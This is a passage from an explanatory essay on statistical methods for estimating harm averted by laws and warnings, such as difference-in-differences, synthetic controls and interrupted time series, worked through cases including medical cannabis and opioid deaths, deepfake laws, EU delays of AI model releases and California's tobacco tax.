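The reason is that β averages two comparisons. Between years 1 and 2, deaths fall by 10 in the early state and stay level in the late one, which correctly gives −10. Between years 2 and 3, the late state passes the law and its deaths fall by 10. The regression uses the early state as the comparison, although it already has the law, and deaths there fall by 40 as the law takes hold. The late state therefore appears to have done 30 worse than it would have without the law:

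$$\beta = \tfrac{1}{2}(-10) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(-10) - (-40)\right] = +10.$$

Andrew Goodman-Bacon proved a general version of this result. *Simple Diagnostics for Two-Way Fixed Effects* (2021) explains that β is a weighted average of every two-by-two comparison the data allow. Some compare a state that passes the law with one that never does or hasn't yet, and these are valid under parallel trends. Others use a state that already has the law as the comparison. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) points out that parallel trends can't justify these, because the assumption is about harm without the law. They are valid only if the law's effect stays constant after it starts.

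The error also shows in the weights that β puts on each effect. In the example, the early state's 50 averted deaths in year 3 get a weight of −½, so the more lives the law saves there in that year, the less effective it appears. *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (2018) shows that negative weights are most likely for states that adopt early and for periods when most states have the law.

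Adding a third state that never passes the law, with 100 deaths every year, reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. The bad comparison still gets a sixth of the weight, and the regression now gives −10, which has the right sign but is less than half of the true average effect of −23.

Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna, two other economists, proposed estimating each effect separately before averaging. For states that adopt in year g, the effect in a later year t is

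$$ATT(g,t) = E[Y_t - Y_{g-1} \mid \text{adopted in } g] - E[Y_t - Y_{g-1} \mid \text{not adopted by } t].$$

Each comparison measures the change since the last year before a state adopted the law, and compares that state only with states that still lack it. With the third state included, this correctly gives effects of −10 and −50 for the early state and −10 for the late one. The evaluator then chooses how to average these estimates. Averaging them by the number of years since adoption, for instance, would show that the law's effect is growing.

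The comparison group can include states that adopt the law later, up to the year they do so, or only states that never adopt it. Stone and colleagues caution that using only never-adopters can introduce its own bias, because it selects states by what they do in the future. Without the third state, nobody could estimate any effect in year 3, because both remaining states have the law by then. The old regression still produces an estimate in that situation, which is one way it can mislead.

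### How far the trends may diverge

None of this helps if the states were already on different paths. Evaluators can't confirm parallel trends, but they can usefully ask how badly the assumption would have to fail before the finding no longer holds. Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth published the standard method for answering this question in 2023.

The method uses the years before the law to judge how far the two states' paths might have diverged after it. Suppose the estimate is −20, as in the first table, and the largest earlier year-to-year change in the gap between the states was 5 deaths. If their paths diverged by no more than that in the law's first year, the true effect is between −25 and −15. The finding that the law reduced deaths fails only if the divergence was at least four times as large as any seen before, so its breakdown value is 4. This calculation ignores sampling error.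 If the 95 percent interval runs from −30 to −10, the breakdown value falls to about 2.

Divergence can also accumulate. If the estimate for the law's third year is −20, three years of drift at 5 deaths a year could account for 15 of those deaths, so the breakdown value is only about 1.3 before sampling error. Estimates of long-run effects are therefore usually more fragile than first-year estimates of the same size.

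A high breakdown value is reassuring only if the past is a fair guide to how far the states could diverge. A shock unlike anything in the earlier data could still overturn the result.

### Medical cannabis and opioid deaths

Such a shock affected research on opioid overdoses. In 2014, Marcus Bachhuber and colleagues used data from 1999 to 2010 to compare US states that had legalized medical cannabis with states that had not. They estimated that opioid overdose death rates in states with the laws were about 25 percent lower than they would have been without them. The proposed explanation was that patients in pain replaced opioids with cannabis, and advocates of legalization cited the result widely.

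Chelsea Shover and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2019 with seven more years of data. They found a similar reduction, of 21 percent, in the data through 2010. When they extended the data through 2017, the same method associated the laws with an increase of 23 percent. They doubted that medical cannabis could have had a large effect in either direction, because only about 2.5 percent of Americans used it, and thought that the association had probably been spurious all along.

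Several things could have produced the reversal. Illicit fentanyl, a synthetic opioid far stronger than heroin, spread through the drug supply after 2013 and reached some regions years before others. Differences between states in when it arrived would break parallel trends, and could not have been detected in data ending in 2010. More states had also passed cannabis laws by 2017, and the new adopters differed from the early ones. Chihuri and Li (2019), in *State marijuana laws and opioid overdose mortality*, note that states have increasingly legalized marijuana as a way to control the opioid epidemic, so worsening overdoses may have led to some of the laws. Comparing new adopters with states that already had the law could have added to the error.

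Later work mostly finds no effect. *Recreational and Medical Cannabis Legalization and Opioid Prescriptions and Mortality* used a newer version of difference-in-differences on data from 2006 to 2020 and found no evidence that recreational or medical cannabis laws changed opioid prescriptions or total opioid overdose deaths. It did find fewer deaths from synthetic opioids after recreational legalization, and the reduction appeared to grow over five years. That might be a real effect that takes time to develop, but states also differed in their exposure to fentanyl during those years. *Cannabis legalization in the US. Where do we go from here?* summarizes research by another group, which also found no change in fatal opioid overdoses after medical cannabis laws.

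Bachhuber and colleagues' estimate was statistically significant, and its confidence interval was far from including an increase of 23 percent. The problem was the comparison rather than chance variation. When a law's effects should last, evaluators could commit in advance to testing their estimate by rerunning the original analysis as new years of data arrive, which takes little work.

### Deepfake laws in 48 states

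American AI laws appear to suit this method because states have acted at different times. Michigan became the 48th state with a deepfake law in August 2025, leaving only New Mexico and Missouri without one, according to 404 Media's *Almost Every State Has Its Own Deepfakes Law Now*.

Two states are too few for a good comparison group. If Missouri's schools started reporting sexual deepfakes more carefully, the data for half the comparison group would change for a reason unrelated to any law. An evaluator could also use states that had not acted yet, of which there were many before 2025. That could reveal the early effects of the first laws, which date from 2019, but those effects may be a poor guide to the laws' effects today because making a convincing fake took more skill then.

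The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law enacted in May 2025, also requires platforms to act quickly on reports of such images. Researchers have studied it with other methods. It applies in New Mexico and Missouri too, so later comparisons can measure only what a state law adds to it.

The 48 laws also differ in what they prohibit. Under Michigan's, creating a sexual deepfake of an identifiable person without consent is a crime punishable by up to a year in jail, and posting one on a website is a felony. Wisconsin's protects only minors. *Statistical methods to estimate the impact of gun policy on gun violence* (Ben-Michael, Doucette and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difficulty with laws on carrying concealed guns. Some states issue a permit to anyone eligible to own a gun and others require no permit, but researchers often combine the two as "right-to-carry" laws. Combining different laws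 gives researchers more data, but the average effect is hard to interpret. They can ask a clearer question by studying each type of law separately, though each analysis then has fewer states to draw on, from a total of only 50 and the District of Columbia.

States also pass other AI laws around the same time as deepfake laws. They enacted almost 150 AI-related laws in 2025, according to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026). If a state passes a deepfake law and a law on chatbots for children in the same session, a later fall in harm to teenagers could be due to either law.

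### Laws that reach beyond their borders

California and New York enacted laws on frontier AI in 2025, and Illinois followed in July 2026 with a requirement for independent safety audits that no other state imposes. Comparing states has a more basic problem here, because these laws regulate developers, and a developer usually sells the same model everywhere. Dunne expects many companies to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as many did with the EU's data protection rules.

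If Dunne is right, comparing harm across states would show no effect even if the laws worked very well. Suppose an audit required by Illinois law leads a company to fix a flaw, and AI-related fraud falls from 100 cases to 70 in both Illinois and Indiana. A difference-in-differences estimate of the law's effect would be zero, although the law averted 60 cases across the two states. Indiana benefited without acting, just as places that did nothing about Y2K benefited from patches made elsewhere.

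A better comparison would be between developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, observes that the modest bills that became law mirror what the industry was already doing. The laws would have required much more change from a company that had neither published a safety framework nor hired outside auditors than from one that had already done both. An evaluator could compare how the safety records of these two kinds of company changed afterward. But the companies that had to change most are probably also less interested in safety, so their records might have diverged from the others' anyway. There are also very few companies to compare, and the same problem would limit a comparison of developers above and below a law's compute cutoff.

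### Delayed releases in Europe

Developers sometimes release a model later in one jurisdiction than in others, or never release it there. Release dates are public, so this effect of regulation is much easier to measure across borders than its effect on harm. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11 percent reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and that the figure for the UK was 7 percent. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26 percent for the EU and 15 percent for the UK.

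GovAI then searched public sources for the main cause of each of the 68 delays and non-releases. It tentatively attributed 56 to regulation and nine to other factors, such as limited computing capacity or language support. The main regulatory barrier was data protection law, especially as it applies to training on personal data. In practice, that means the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*.

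These attributions rely on judgment, and a company whose product was not ready may prefer to blame a regulator for the delay. Comparing the EU with the UK offers a partial check. Their data protection laws are broadly similar, so the laws' wording is unlikely to explain why the EU had more delays. GovAI thinks the likely reasons are stricter enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on how the rules apply to language models.

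GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had caused any delays. This is little evidence of what the Act will do, because its rules for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the data and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. No publicly released models were delayed in either place in the first five months of 2026, but that is a short period. If the four companies released 40 models in those months, zero delays would still be consistent with a true delay rate of up to about 7 percent.

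Difference-in-differences could give a better answer over the next few years. An evaluator would take the change in the EU's delay rate after August 2026 and subtract the change in the UK's. Using the UK as the comparison helps exclude delays caused by other barriers. In June 2026, for example, the US government barred people who were not US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, according to CSIS. An evaluator who simply compared the EU with the United States could easily blame the AI Act for delays caused by such restrictions. Subtracting the UK's change removes those delays, provided the restrictions affect the EU and the UK equally. The estimate would be too small if companies plan a single European launch and hold a model back from the UK because of EU rules.

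Delays in releasing a product could help researchers measure the harm it causes, although a delay is not itself averted harm and may keep people from a useful product. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached the EU as a web app 71 days after its American release. If the model increased a harm such as fraud, that harm should have risen in the United States relative to the EU during those weeks, and the gap should have narrowed once Europeans got the app. The test would be imperfect because European developers could use the model from the first day and build it into their own products.

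## Synthetic controls for a single jurisdiction

Often only one state or country acts on a warning, and the estimate of harm averted can then depend heavily on which untreated place the evaluator picks as a comparison. A synthetic control instead uses a weighted average of a group of untreated places, called the donor pool. The weights make the average resemble the treated place as closely as possible in the years before the response.

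Suppose a country passes a safety law at the start of year 4 and two similar countries never do. With invented numbers, annual deaths are:

| Year | Country with the law | Donor A | Donor B | Half A, half B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 110 | 70 | 90 |
| 3 | 80 | 110 | 50 | 80 |
| 4 | 50 (law) | 110 | 30 | 70 |

Neither donor is a good comparison by itself, because deaths were flat in A and falling twice as fast in B as in the country with the law. Difference-in-differences gives an estimate of 30 averted deaths using A and 10 using B. The equally weighted average of A and B matches the country exactly in all three earlier years and reaches 70 deaths in year 4, so the synthetic control estimate is 20 averted deaths.

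### Finding the weights

The evaluator first assembles the donor pool. It should contain places that resemble the treated one, adopted no similar response during the study, and were not affected by the treated place's response. The evaluator then lists predictors of the harm, usually including its level in several past years.

A computer then searches for the weights. If X₁ holds the predictors for the treated unit and X₀ holds the same predictors for the J donors, it finds the weights W that minimize

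$$(X_1 - X_0 W)'\, V\, (X_1 - X_0 W) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_j \ge 0, \;\; \sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_j = 1.$$

This is a squared distance between the treated unit and the blend, and V sets how much each predictor counts. The software usually picks the V whose blend best tracks the treated unit's harm before the response. The evaluator then holds the weights fixed and applies them to the donors' later harm:

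$$\hat{Y}_{1t}(0) = \sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_j Y_{jt}.$$

Subtracting the observed harm gives the harm averted in year t.

Because the weights can't be negative and must sum to one, the blend always stays within the range of the donors. This prevents extrapolation, but the method fails for extreme cases. If the treated country had 150 deaths a year and no donor had more than 110, no set of weights would match it.

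Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010), in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, explain why a long pre-treatment history matters. Harm may depend on unmeasured factors, such as attitudes to risk, whose influence changes from year to year. Difference-in-differences removes confounding from these factors only if their influence stays constant. A blend that tracks harm in the treated unit through many years of such changes probably has a similar mix of these factors. With only a few periods, the weights can match random fluctuations instead, which makes the blend a poor guide to the harm that would have occurred later without the treatment.

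Choosing the weights doesn't require data from after the response, so an evaluator can register them before seeing whether they make the response look effective.

### Why the p-value has a floor

A synthetic control usually has one treated unit, so the ordinary formulas for a confidence interval don't apply. Evaluators run placebo tests instead. They treat each donor in turn as if it had acted, build a synthetic version of it from the other units, and measure how far the two diverge afterward.

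Some donors match their synthetic versions badly before the start date, so a large later gap means little for them. To correct for this, evaluators usually divide each unit's average squared gap after the response by its average squared gap before it, then rank all J + 1 units by this ratio.

If the response did nothing, and the treated unit was no more likely than any other to have an unusual few years, each unit has the same chance of coming first. The p-value is therefore the treated unit's rank divided by the number of units, and the smallest it can be is

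$$p_{\min} = \frac{1}{J+1}.$$

With nine donors, the smallest possible p-value is 0.10, even if the law eliminated the harm overnight. Reaching the usual 0.05 threshold takes at least 19 donors. Since governments don't pass laws at random, the p-value is best read as a measure of how unusual the treated unit's path was.

### California's tobacco law

In November 1988, California voters passed Proposition 99, which raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack from January 1989 and paid for anti-smoking education and advertising. It also prompted many local bans on indoor smoking. Cigarette sales fell sharply afterward, but they had already been falling, and they were falling in other states too.

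Abadie and colleagues used annual sales per person from 1970 to 2000, which gave them 19 years before the law. They removed four states that adopted their own tobacco programs and seven that raised cigarette taxes by 50 cents or more, leaving 38 donors. An average of those 38 was a poor match, with 114 packs per person in 1988 against California's 90. The synthetic California had 92 and was made up of only five states:

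| State | Weight |
|---|---|
| Utah | 0.334 |
| Nevada | 0.234 |
| Montana | 0.199 |
| Colorado | 0.164 |
| Connecticut | 0.069 |

From 1989 to 2000, Californians bought on average almost 20 fewer packs per person each year than the synthetic California, a reduction of about 25 percent. The gap grew over time and reached 26 packs in 2000. Over the twelve years it adds up to nearly 240 packs per resident.

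California's average squared gap was about 130 times as large after the law as before it. This was the highest ratio among the 39 states, so the p-value was 1/39, or 0.026, the lowest possible with that many states. The method failed for New Hampshire in the placebo runs. New Hampshire had the highest sales in the pool every year before 1989, so no blend of other states could reproduce them, and its average squared gap over those years was 3,437, compared with about 3 for California.

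An earlier regression estimated a reduction of 14 packs in 1997, compared with 24 from the synthetic control. Part of the difference is probably due to the comparison group, because the regression used the rest of the country, including states such as Massachusetts that had copied California's program.

Spillover could bias the estimate in either direction. If California's campaign turned people in Utah or Nevada against smoking, the true effect was larger than 20 packs. But the sales figures come from tax records, so cigarettes smuggled into California would make the drop in smoking look larger than it was. Abadie and colleagues argue that smuggling would have had to grow enormously to explain a gap of this size. Sales are also an intermediate outcome, so calculating deaths averted would require a further estimate.

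Later work has mostly confirmed the calculation. The usual search for V can get stuck before reaching the best solution, so Abadie and Shang (2026), in *Synthetic Control*, derived a method guaranteed to find it. Their method selects the same five states, changes no weight by more than 0.004, and gives almost the same effect. *A L-infinity Norm Synthetic Control Approach* (2025) spreads the weight more evenly across states, so the result depends less on any one of them, and also finds that sales fell.

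### Seven estimates from the same data

The choice of counterfactual matters far more than the choice of algorithm. Mendez, in *Six Ways to Evaluate a Policy using R*, applied six families of methods, one of them in two versions, to the California data:

| Source of the counterfactual | Effect, in packs per person per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| California's straight-line trend, 1970–1988 | −28.3 | 1989–2000 |
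| California's average, 1984–1988 | −27.0 | 1989–1993 |
| Separate lines before and after the law | −20.1 | Start of 1989 |
| Synthetic control | −18.9 | 1989–2000 |
| Bayesian forecast based on the donor states | −12.8 | 1989–2000 |
| Nevada (difference-in-differences) | −5.7 | 1989–1993 |
| Automatically selected forecasting model | +4.5 | 1989–2000 |

The forecasting model in the last row was fitted only to California's own 19 years of data. The decline in smoking was getting steeper in the late 1980s, and the model continued that steepening to 2000, so it predicted less smoking than actually occurred. This is why the row appears to show that an anti-smoking program made Californians smoke more. The model's 95 percent range runs from −29 to +38, so the data barely constrain its estimate.

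The Nevada estimate is small because sales there fell by 21 packs, while California's fell by 27. Nevada is a reasonable choice, since it makes up almost a quarter of the synthetic California, but with only one comparison state, anything peculiar to that state can affect the estimate. The comparison also covers only the first five years, when the law's effect was still growing.

Mendez treats the three estimates between −13 and −20 as a consensus. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because the −20.1 is only the drop at the moment the law took effect. The same fitted lines imply that the gap then widened by 1.49 packs a year. Averaged over the twelve years, the effect is

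$$-20.06 - 5.5 \times 1.49 \approx -28.3,$$

which is the estimate in the first row. The two methods use the same counterfactual and report different quantities. That leaves the synthetic control and the Bayesian forecast, which both rely on the donor states, and the forecast's 95 percent interval, from −32 to +6, includes zero.

The synthetic control is still the most credible of the seven. It accounts for the national decline in smoking, which methods based on California alone cannot, and anyone can check that it reproduced 19 years of California's cigarette sales.

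### Was California already pulling away?

A close match to past data is weaker evidence that a synthetic control is accurate when the weights were chosen to produce that match. *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit* (Spruk, 2026) therefore chooses the weights using sales from 1970 to 1979 and tests them on sales from 1980 to 1988.

If a gap was already opening in the 1980s, it might have kept widening without any law. Spruk's analysis allows for widening at any steady rate and calculates how much that rate could have changed before the finding no longer holds. This resembles the breakdown value for parallel trends, except that only a change in that rate counts as a violation.

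The California finding holds only if there is very little bending. When Spruk ran the same analysis on the 38 donors, 34 bent by more than that limit. With an allowance for bending calibrated from the donors, the estimate is 4.6 fewer packs per person, with an interval from 46 fewer to 37 more. Another well-known synthetic control result, that reunification reduced West Germany's output per person, holds up under the same test.

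The test is demanding because its weights come from ten years of data instead of nineteen, which produces a different blend of states, led by Nevada and Connecticut. The interval is also wide enough to be compatible with an effect twice as large as the original estimate. But the objection has some force because California's cigarette sales had been falling faster than other states' since the late 1970s. The placebo rank is good evidence that something unusual happened in California after 1988. Attributing all of it to Proposition 99 also requires assuming that California's sales would not have diverged from the donor states' anyway.

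This kind of uncertainty matters more when the outcome is a count of lives. For example, the estimate that Florida's opioid policies averted 3,705 deaths has a wide uncertainty range, and a reader who sees only the central figure will think it much more certain than it is.

### Sweden without a lockdown

Unlike most of Europe, Sweden did not impose a mandatory lockdown in the spring of 2020. Several economists have used synthetic controls to estimate how many deaths a lockdown would have averted there. The donors are the countries that acted, which reverses the usual design. A weighted average of Denmark, Finland, Norway and others represents Sweden with a lockdown, and any excess of actual over synthetic deaths is the estimated harm that Sweden could have averted.

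Herby (2026), in *A Critique of Synthetic Control Method Studies on Covid-19 Policy*, reviews five of these studies and rejects them all. The studies are by Born, Dietrich and Müller; Latour, Peracchi and Spagnolo; Conyon and Thomsen; Cho; and Ege, Mellace and Menon. Herby is also one of Steve Hanke's coauthors on the disputed working paper about lockdowns.

| Study | Data before the lockdown date | Main estimate | Placebo p-value |
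|---|---|---|---|
| Born and colleagues | 13 days | A lockdown would have cut deaths by 38% | None |
| Latour and colleagues | 15 days | A lockdown would have cut deaths by 40% | None |
| Conyon and Thomsen | 24 days | Deaths were 160–200% higher than in synthetic Sweden | None |
| Cho | 25 days | A lockdown would have cut excess mortality by 25 percentage points | 0.097, for infections |
| Ege and colleagues | 20 weeks | A lockdown would have averted about 3,420 deaths | 0.17, by Herby's count |

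Herby's main objection is to the second column. Abadie and colleagues had 19 years of data for matching California, while four of these studies had less than four weeks. At that stage a country's figures depended mostly on when travelers had brought the virus in and how many people it was testing, so two countries could have the same count in mid-March but very different epidemics.

To demonstrate the problem, Herby treated Sweden as four separate countries, grouping regions by the week of their winter school holiday. Families from regions with a holiday in week 9, including Stockholm, had gone skiing in the Alps while the virus was spreading there unnoticed. All four groups had the same policy, yet the estimated benefit of a lockdown was substantial only in the week 9 regions, and even there it was not statistically significant. In the other three groups the estimate was small, and by the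 end of the summer it had turned negative.

Herby argues that a sound method would have given similar results for all four parts of the country. That doesn't follow, because a lockdown can avert many deaths only where many people would otherwise have caught the virus. Someone who believed that lockdowns work would also expect the largest effect in Stockholm, and Herby concedes that a lockdown might have saved lives there. However, the split shows that the national estimate comes almost entirely from one part of the country, where early infections are also most likely to have confounded it.

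The objection about statistical significance is stronger. Three of the studies ran no placebo test on the donors. Ege and colleagues ran one and considered their result significant. But Herby counts at least four of their 29 donors with a final gap as large as Sweden's, so the p-value is at least 5/30. Cho's result for infections became significant only after about 100 days, in mid-June. Recorded cases in Sweden were then rising while deaths and intensive care admissions were falling, which suggests that the rise came from more testing.

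Herby also objects that some studies find a fall in deaths too soon for a lockdown to have caused it, since people who die of COVID-19 do so 26 days after infection on average. The five studies can reasonably be defended against this objection. Born and colleagues found a delay of three to four weeks and Cho found one of about five weeks, both biologically plausible. Latour and colleagues did report effects within a week, but they allowed for an 18-day lag when they analyzed deaths. Herby's most extreme example, a 75 percent fall in deaths after ten days, comes from a study of school closures in other countries.

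Ege and colleagues matched countries on 20 weeks of excess deaths, which also partly answers the complaint about short histories. But most of those weeks came before the virus was killing many people in Europe, so they show how a country's winter mortality behaves and very little about how fast COVID-19 was about to spread there.

All five studies find effects in the same direction, but they share most of their donors, so any error from the Nordic countries' lighter early outbreaks would affect them all. Researchers may also have been drawn to places where the first wave was bad. Nine of the twelve synthetic control studies of lockdowns that Herby lists are about Sweden, Italy or New York. If evaluators mostly study the hardest-hit places, they will tend to mistake early bad luck for the effect of bad policy.

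These studies are therefore weak evidence that a lockdown would have saved thousands of Swedish lives. A p-value of 0.17 from 30 countries is still compatible with a large effect, so they are not evidence that a lockdown would have saved no one.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act and the closure of MrDeepfakes

The TAKE IT DOWN Act made it a federal crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. The law applies in every state, so no untreated state can serve as a donor. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro instead found donors within the websites where people share such images. They compared each site's deepfake section with a blend of its other pornography sections, which the law should have affected much less. An outage or a surge in visitors affects the whole site, so its effect largely cancels out in the comparison.

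The House of Representatives passed the Act on April 28, 2025. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for this material, shut down and said that a critical service provider had cut it off. Nobody has confirmed that the Act was the reason. The two events were too close together to separate, so Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated them as one. They followed three other sites for about five months afterward: 4chan, and two that they call A and B to avoid sending them visitors. The gaps are weekly averages:

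| Site and section | Measure | Gap from synthetic control | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |
| A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| A, deepfakes | New contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| B, AI-generated | New contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
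| B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |

Five of the seven measures rose by more than in any placebo run, and none fell significantly. If the law and the shutdown frightened people away from these sites, the effect was too small to outweigh whatever was drawing them in.

The evidence is strongest for site A, which has a section specifically for deepfakes and rules about what belongs there. The evidence for the other two sites is weaker. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro count the 4chan result as significant because its p-value of 0.10 is the lowest that ten units allow, but a p-value of 0.10 is still weak evidence. 4chan had also been offline from April 14 to 25, so its sections were recovering from the outage just as the House voted. On site B, the AI-generated label was fairly new and can include pictures of people who don't exist. The fakes and celebrities labels, which more clearly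 involve real people, show no significant change, although users may have started to avoid those labels once the law was coming.

Site A's deepfake section began to outgrow its synthetic control in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro reran the analysis with a start date of March 16, the deadline for websites to submit a risk assessment under Britain's Online Safety Act. The gap in posts rose from 737 to 763 a week, and the gap in new contributors fell from 111 to 103. For posts, the ratio of error after the start date to error before it rose from 79 to 635, because the weeks of divergence were no longer in the period that the synthetic control was supposed to match.

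The backdated check confirms that the section grew faster than the rest of the site, but it makes the Act a less likely cause, since much of the divergence came before the House vote. Users might have anticipated the law or reacted to the British one. A simpler possibility is that AI image tools were getting better and easier to use, which would increase deepfakes but not the other kinds of pornography in the donor pool. The method can't remove a confounder that affects only the treated section and becomes stronger after the start date.

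### Three sites are not the total

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the Act and the shutdown moved deepfake activity around without reducing it overall. Their data cover only places where activity could have moved to, and the total also includes the site that closed and every site they didn't observe:

$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = \Delta_{\text{three sites}} + \Delta_{\text{MrDeepfakes}} + \Delta_{\text{everywhere else}}.$$

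Suppose the closed site would have had 1,000 posts a week, and the three remaining sites gained 400. If nothing changed elsewhere, the total fell by 600. If other sites and private chat groups gained 800, the total rose by 200. The data from the three sites would be the same in both cases.

Earlier research cited by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro recorded 48,734 posts on MrDeepfakes, or about 134 a week over the site's seven years. Site A alone gained more than five times that number per week. MrDeepfakes may have been much busier in 2025 than its average, but the total number of posts probably did rise. The size of the gap also makes it unlikely that most of site A's growth came from people who had moved there from MrDeepfakes, and favors a general boom in deepfakes as the main explanation. If that boom would have happened anyway, the growth it produced is not an effect of the law.

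Posts are also a rough measure of harm. A video that a million people watch on a well-known site probably harms its victim more than a picture that a few dozen people see in an obscure forum, yet each counts as one post. If the shutdown scattered a large audience among smaller sites, harm could have fallen while the number of posts rose. Harm could also have risen, since most of the 4chan requests seemed to target private individuals such as classmates and coworkers, who may be harmed most by a small audience of people they know.

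The study could not test the duty to remove images on request, the part of the Act most likely to help victims. The Act, signed in May 2025, gave platforms a year to set up a removal process, but the data end in September 2025.

A repeated survey asking a random sample of people whether anyone had made a sexual deepfake of them would give a better estimate of total harm. It would cover images on every site, including private groups, as long as the victims had found out about them. Unlike a count of removal requests, its estimate would not rise just because the Act encouraged people to report.

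## Before-and-after series in one place

When a national tax or rule reaches everyone on the same day, the evaluator can still estimate Y(0) from the place's own past. An interrupted time series fits a trend to the harm before the response and extends it past the start date, assuming the old trend would have continued.

The usual model is a segmented regression:

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 D_t + \beta_3 (t - t_0) D_t + \varepsilon_t$$

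Y is the harm in period t, and D is 0 before the response starts at t₀ and 1 from then on. β₀ sets the level of the old trend and β₁ its slope. β₂ is the immediate change in level, and β₃ is the change in slope. The harm averted in period t is therefore −[β₂ + β₃(t − t₀)].

Suppose a safety law starts in year 5. With invented numbers:

| Year | Deaths | Old trend | Averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | |
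| 2 | 96 | 96 | |
| 3 | 92 | 92 | |
| 4 | 88 | 88 | |
| 5 | 74 (law) | 84 | 10 |
| 6 | 68 | 80 | 12 |
| 7 | 62 | 76 | 14 |
| 8 | 56 | 72 | 16 |

Deaths were falling by 4 a year before the law. The law cut them by 10 at once and made them fall by a further 2 a year, so it averted 52 deaths in four years. Comparing the average before the law (94) with the average after it (65) would give 116 deaths averted, because that difference includes the decline that was already under way.

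### When the old trend misleads

Bad months tend to cluster, since a cold spell or a drug shortage can last more than a month. The standard formulas treat each month as independent evidence, so their intervals are too narrow. A long run of months on the same side of the fitted line is a sign of this problem, and evaluators can check for it by correlating each month's error with the previous month's. If that correlation is 0.5, the interval for a long-run average should be about 1.7 times as wide.

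Seasons cause a different error. If road deaths peak every December, a law that starts in January will look effective by spring even if it does nothing. Residuals that repeat every twelve months are the sign of this problem, and adding a separate term for each calendar month to the model usually fixes it.

Another event at the same date is harder to deal with because the evaluator can't detect it from the series alone. Lithuania tightened its alcohol laws in 2008 and 2009 during a severe recession, which *Alcohol control policies add to secular trends in all-cause mortality rates* describes as a time of high unemployment and emigration. The evaluator has to search the public record for such events, then run a placebo test on people or outcomes that the response could not have affected.

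The old trend might also have changed without the law. If the yearly fall of 4 in the invented series would have grown to 6, 8, 10 and 12 anyway, there would have been 272 deaths in years 5 to 8 without the law instead of 312, and the law averted 12 deaths instead of 52. An estimate may be unreliable if it depends heavily on the shape of the fitted trend, as in *Six Ways to Evaluate a Policy using R*, where estimates of how California's tobacco law changed sales range from −28 to +4.5 packs. A useful check is to fit the model without the last year or two before the law and see whether it predicts them.

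The last pitfall is choosing the start date after seeing the data. Testing 20 unrelated dates at the usual 5 percent level gives a 64 percent chance of at least one false finding. Picking a single policy from a long list without a reason carries the same risk. *Classifying Alcohol Control Policies* narrowed such a list with strict criteria for policies likely to have the largest effect, and only three dates in Lithuania between 2000 and 2019 met them.

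### Laws that follow a bad year

Regression to the mean is the most important pitfall for this subject. People issue warnings and pass laws after unusually bad periods, which are partly due to bad luck that tends not to repeat.

Suppose a country averages 10 serious accidents every six months, with only chance variation around that average, and its government passes a safety law whenever the count reaches 15. The counts that lead to a law will average 16.2, and the counts that follow will average 10 even if the law does nothing. A useless law will therefore appear to cut accidents by 38 percent on average, and accidents will fall after about 95 percent of such laws.

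More generally, if μ is the long-run average and ρ is the correlation between one period and the next, the expected count after a count of y is roughly

$$E[Y_{\text{next}} \mid Y_{\text{now}} = y] = \mu + \rho\,(y - \mu).$$

If the average count is 10 and the correlation ρ between successive periods is 0.5, a count of 16 is followed by 13 on average, so half of the excess disappears by itself. The bad period is a fair baseline only when ρ is 1, meaning that the whole increase persists.

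Fitting a trend can make this worse. Suppose annual deaths are 100, 100, 100 and 130 before a law that has no effect, then 100 in each of the next four years. Because of the one bad year, the fitted line rises by 9 deaths a year and predicts 130, 139, 148 and 157, so the law appears to avert 174 deaths. Comparing average deaths before and after the law gives an error of only 30. A longer history helps. With nine ordinary years before the bad one, the trend method's error is 58.

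Leaving out the bad year correctly gives zero here. But if the 130 had been the start of a lasting increase, caused by the arrival of a more dangerous drug for example, the law would have averted 120 deaths, and leaving out that year would have hidden all of them. When harm returns to its old average after a spike without going below it, either explanation could be right.

An evaluator can estimate how far harm would have fallen without any action by finding earlier spikes that nobody acted on, in the same place or in similar ones, and measuring how far harm fell afterward. Adding an ordinary comparison group doesn't solve the problem, because harm wouldn't be expected to fall by the same amount in places that hadn't had a chance spike.

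The monthly count of incidents involving self-driving cars reverts to the mean quickly. Abraham and colleagues fitted a forecasting model to the AI Incident Database, which is compiled from media reports, and found that a shock to the monthly count faded almost completely within a month. After 4 incidents in February 2025, adjusted for reporting delays, the model predicted 0.8 for March. Anyone evaluating a rule introduced at the end of that February should therefore have expected an 80 percent fall even if the rule had no effect.

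### Britain's seat-belt law

Britain made seat belts compulsory for drivers and front-seat passengers on January 31, 1983. The case suits the method well because Parliament had approved the law in 1981 after years of argument, so the start date was not a reaction to a sudden spike in casualties. The government told the House of Commons that belt wearing had never exceeded 40 percent before the law and rose at once to about 95 percent (Hansard, *seat belts*).

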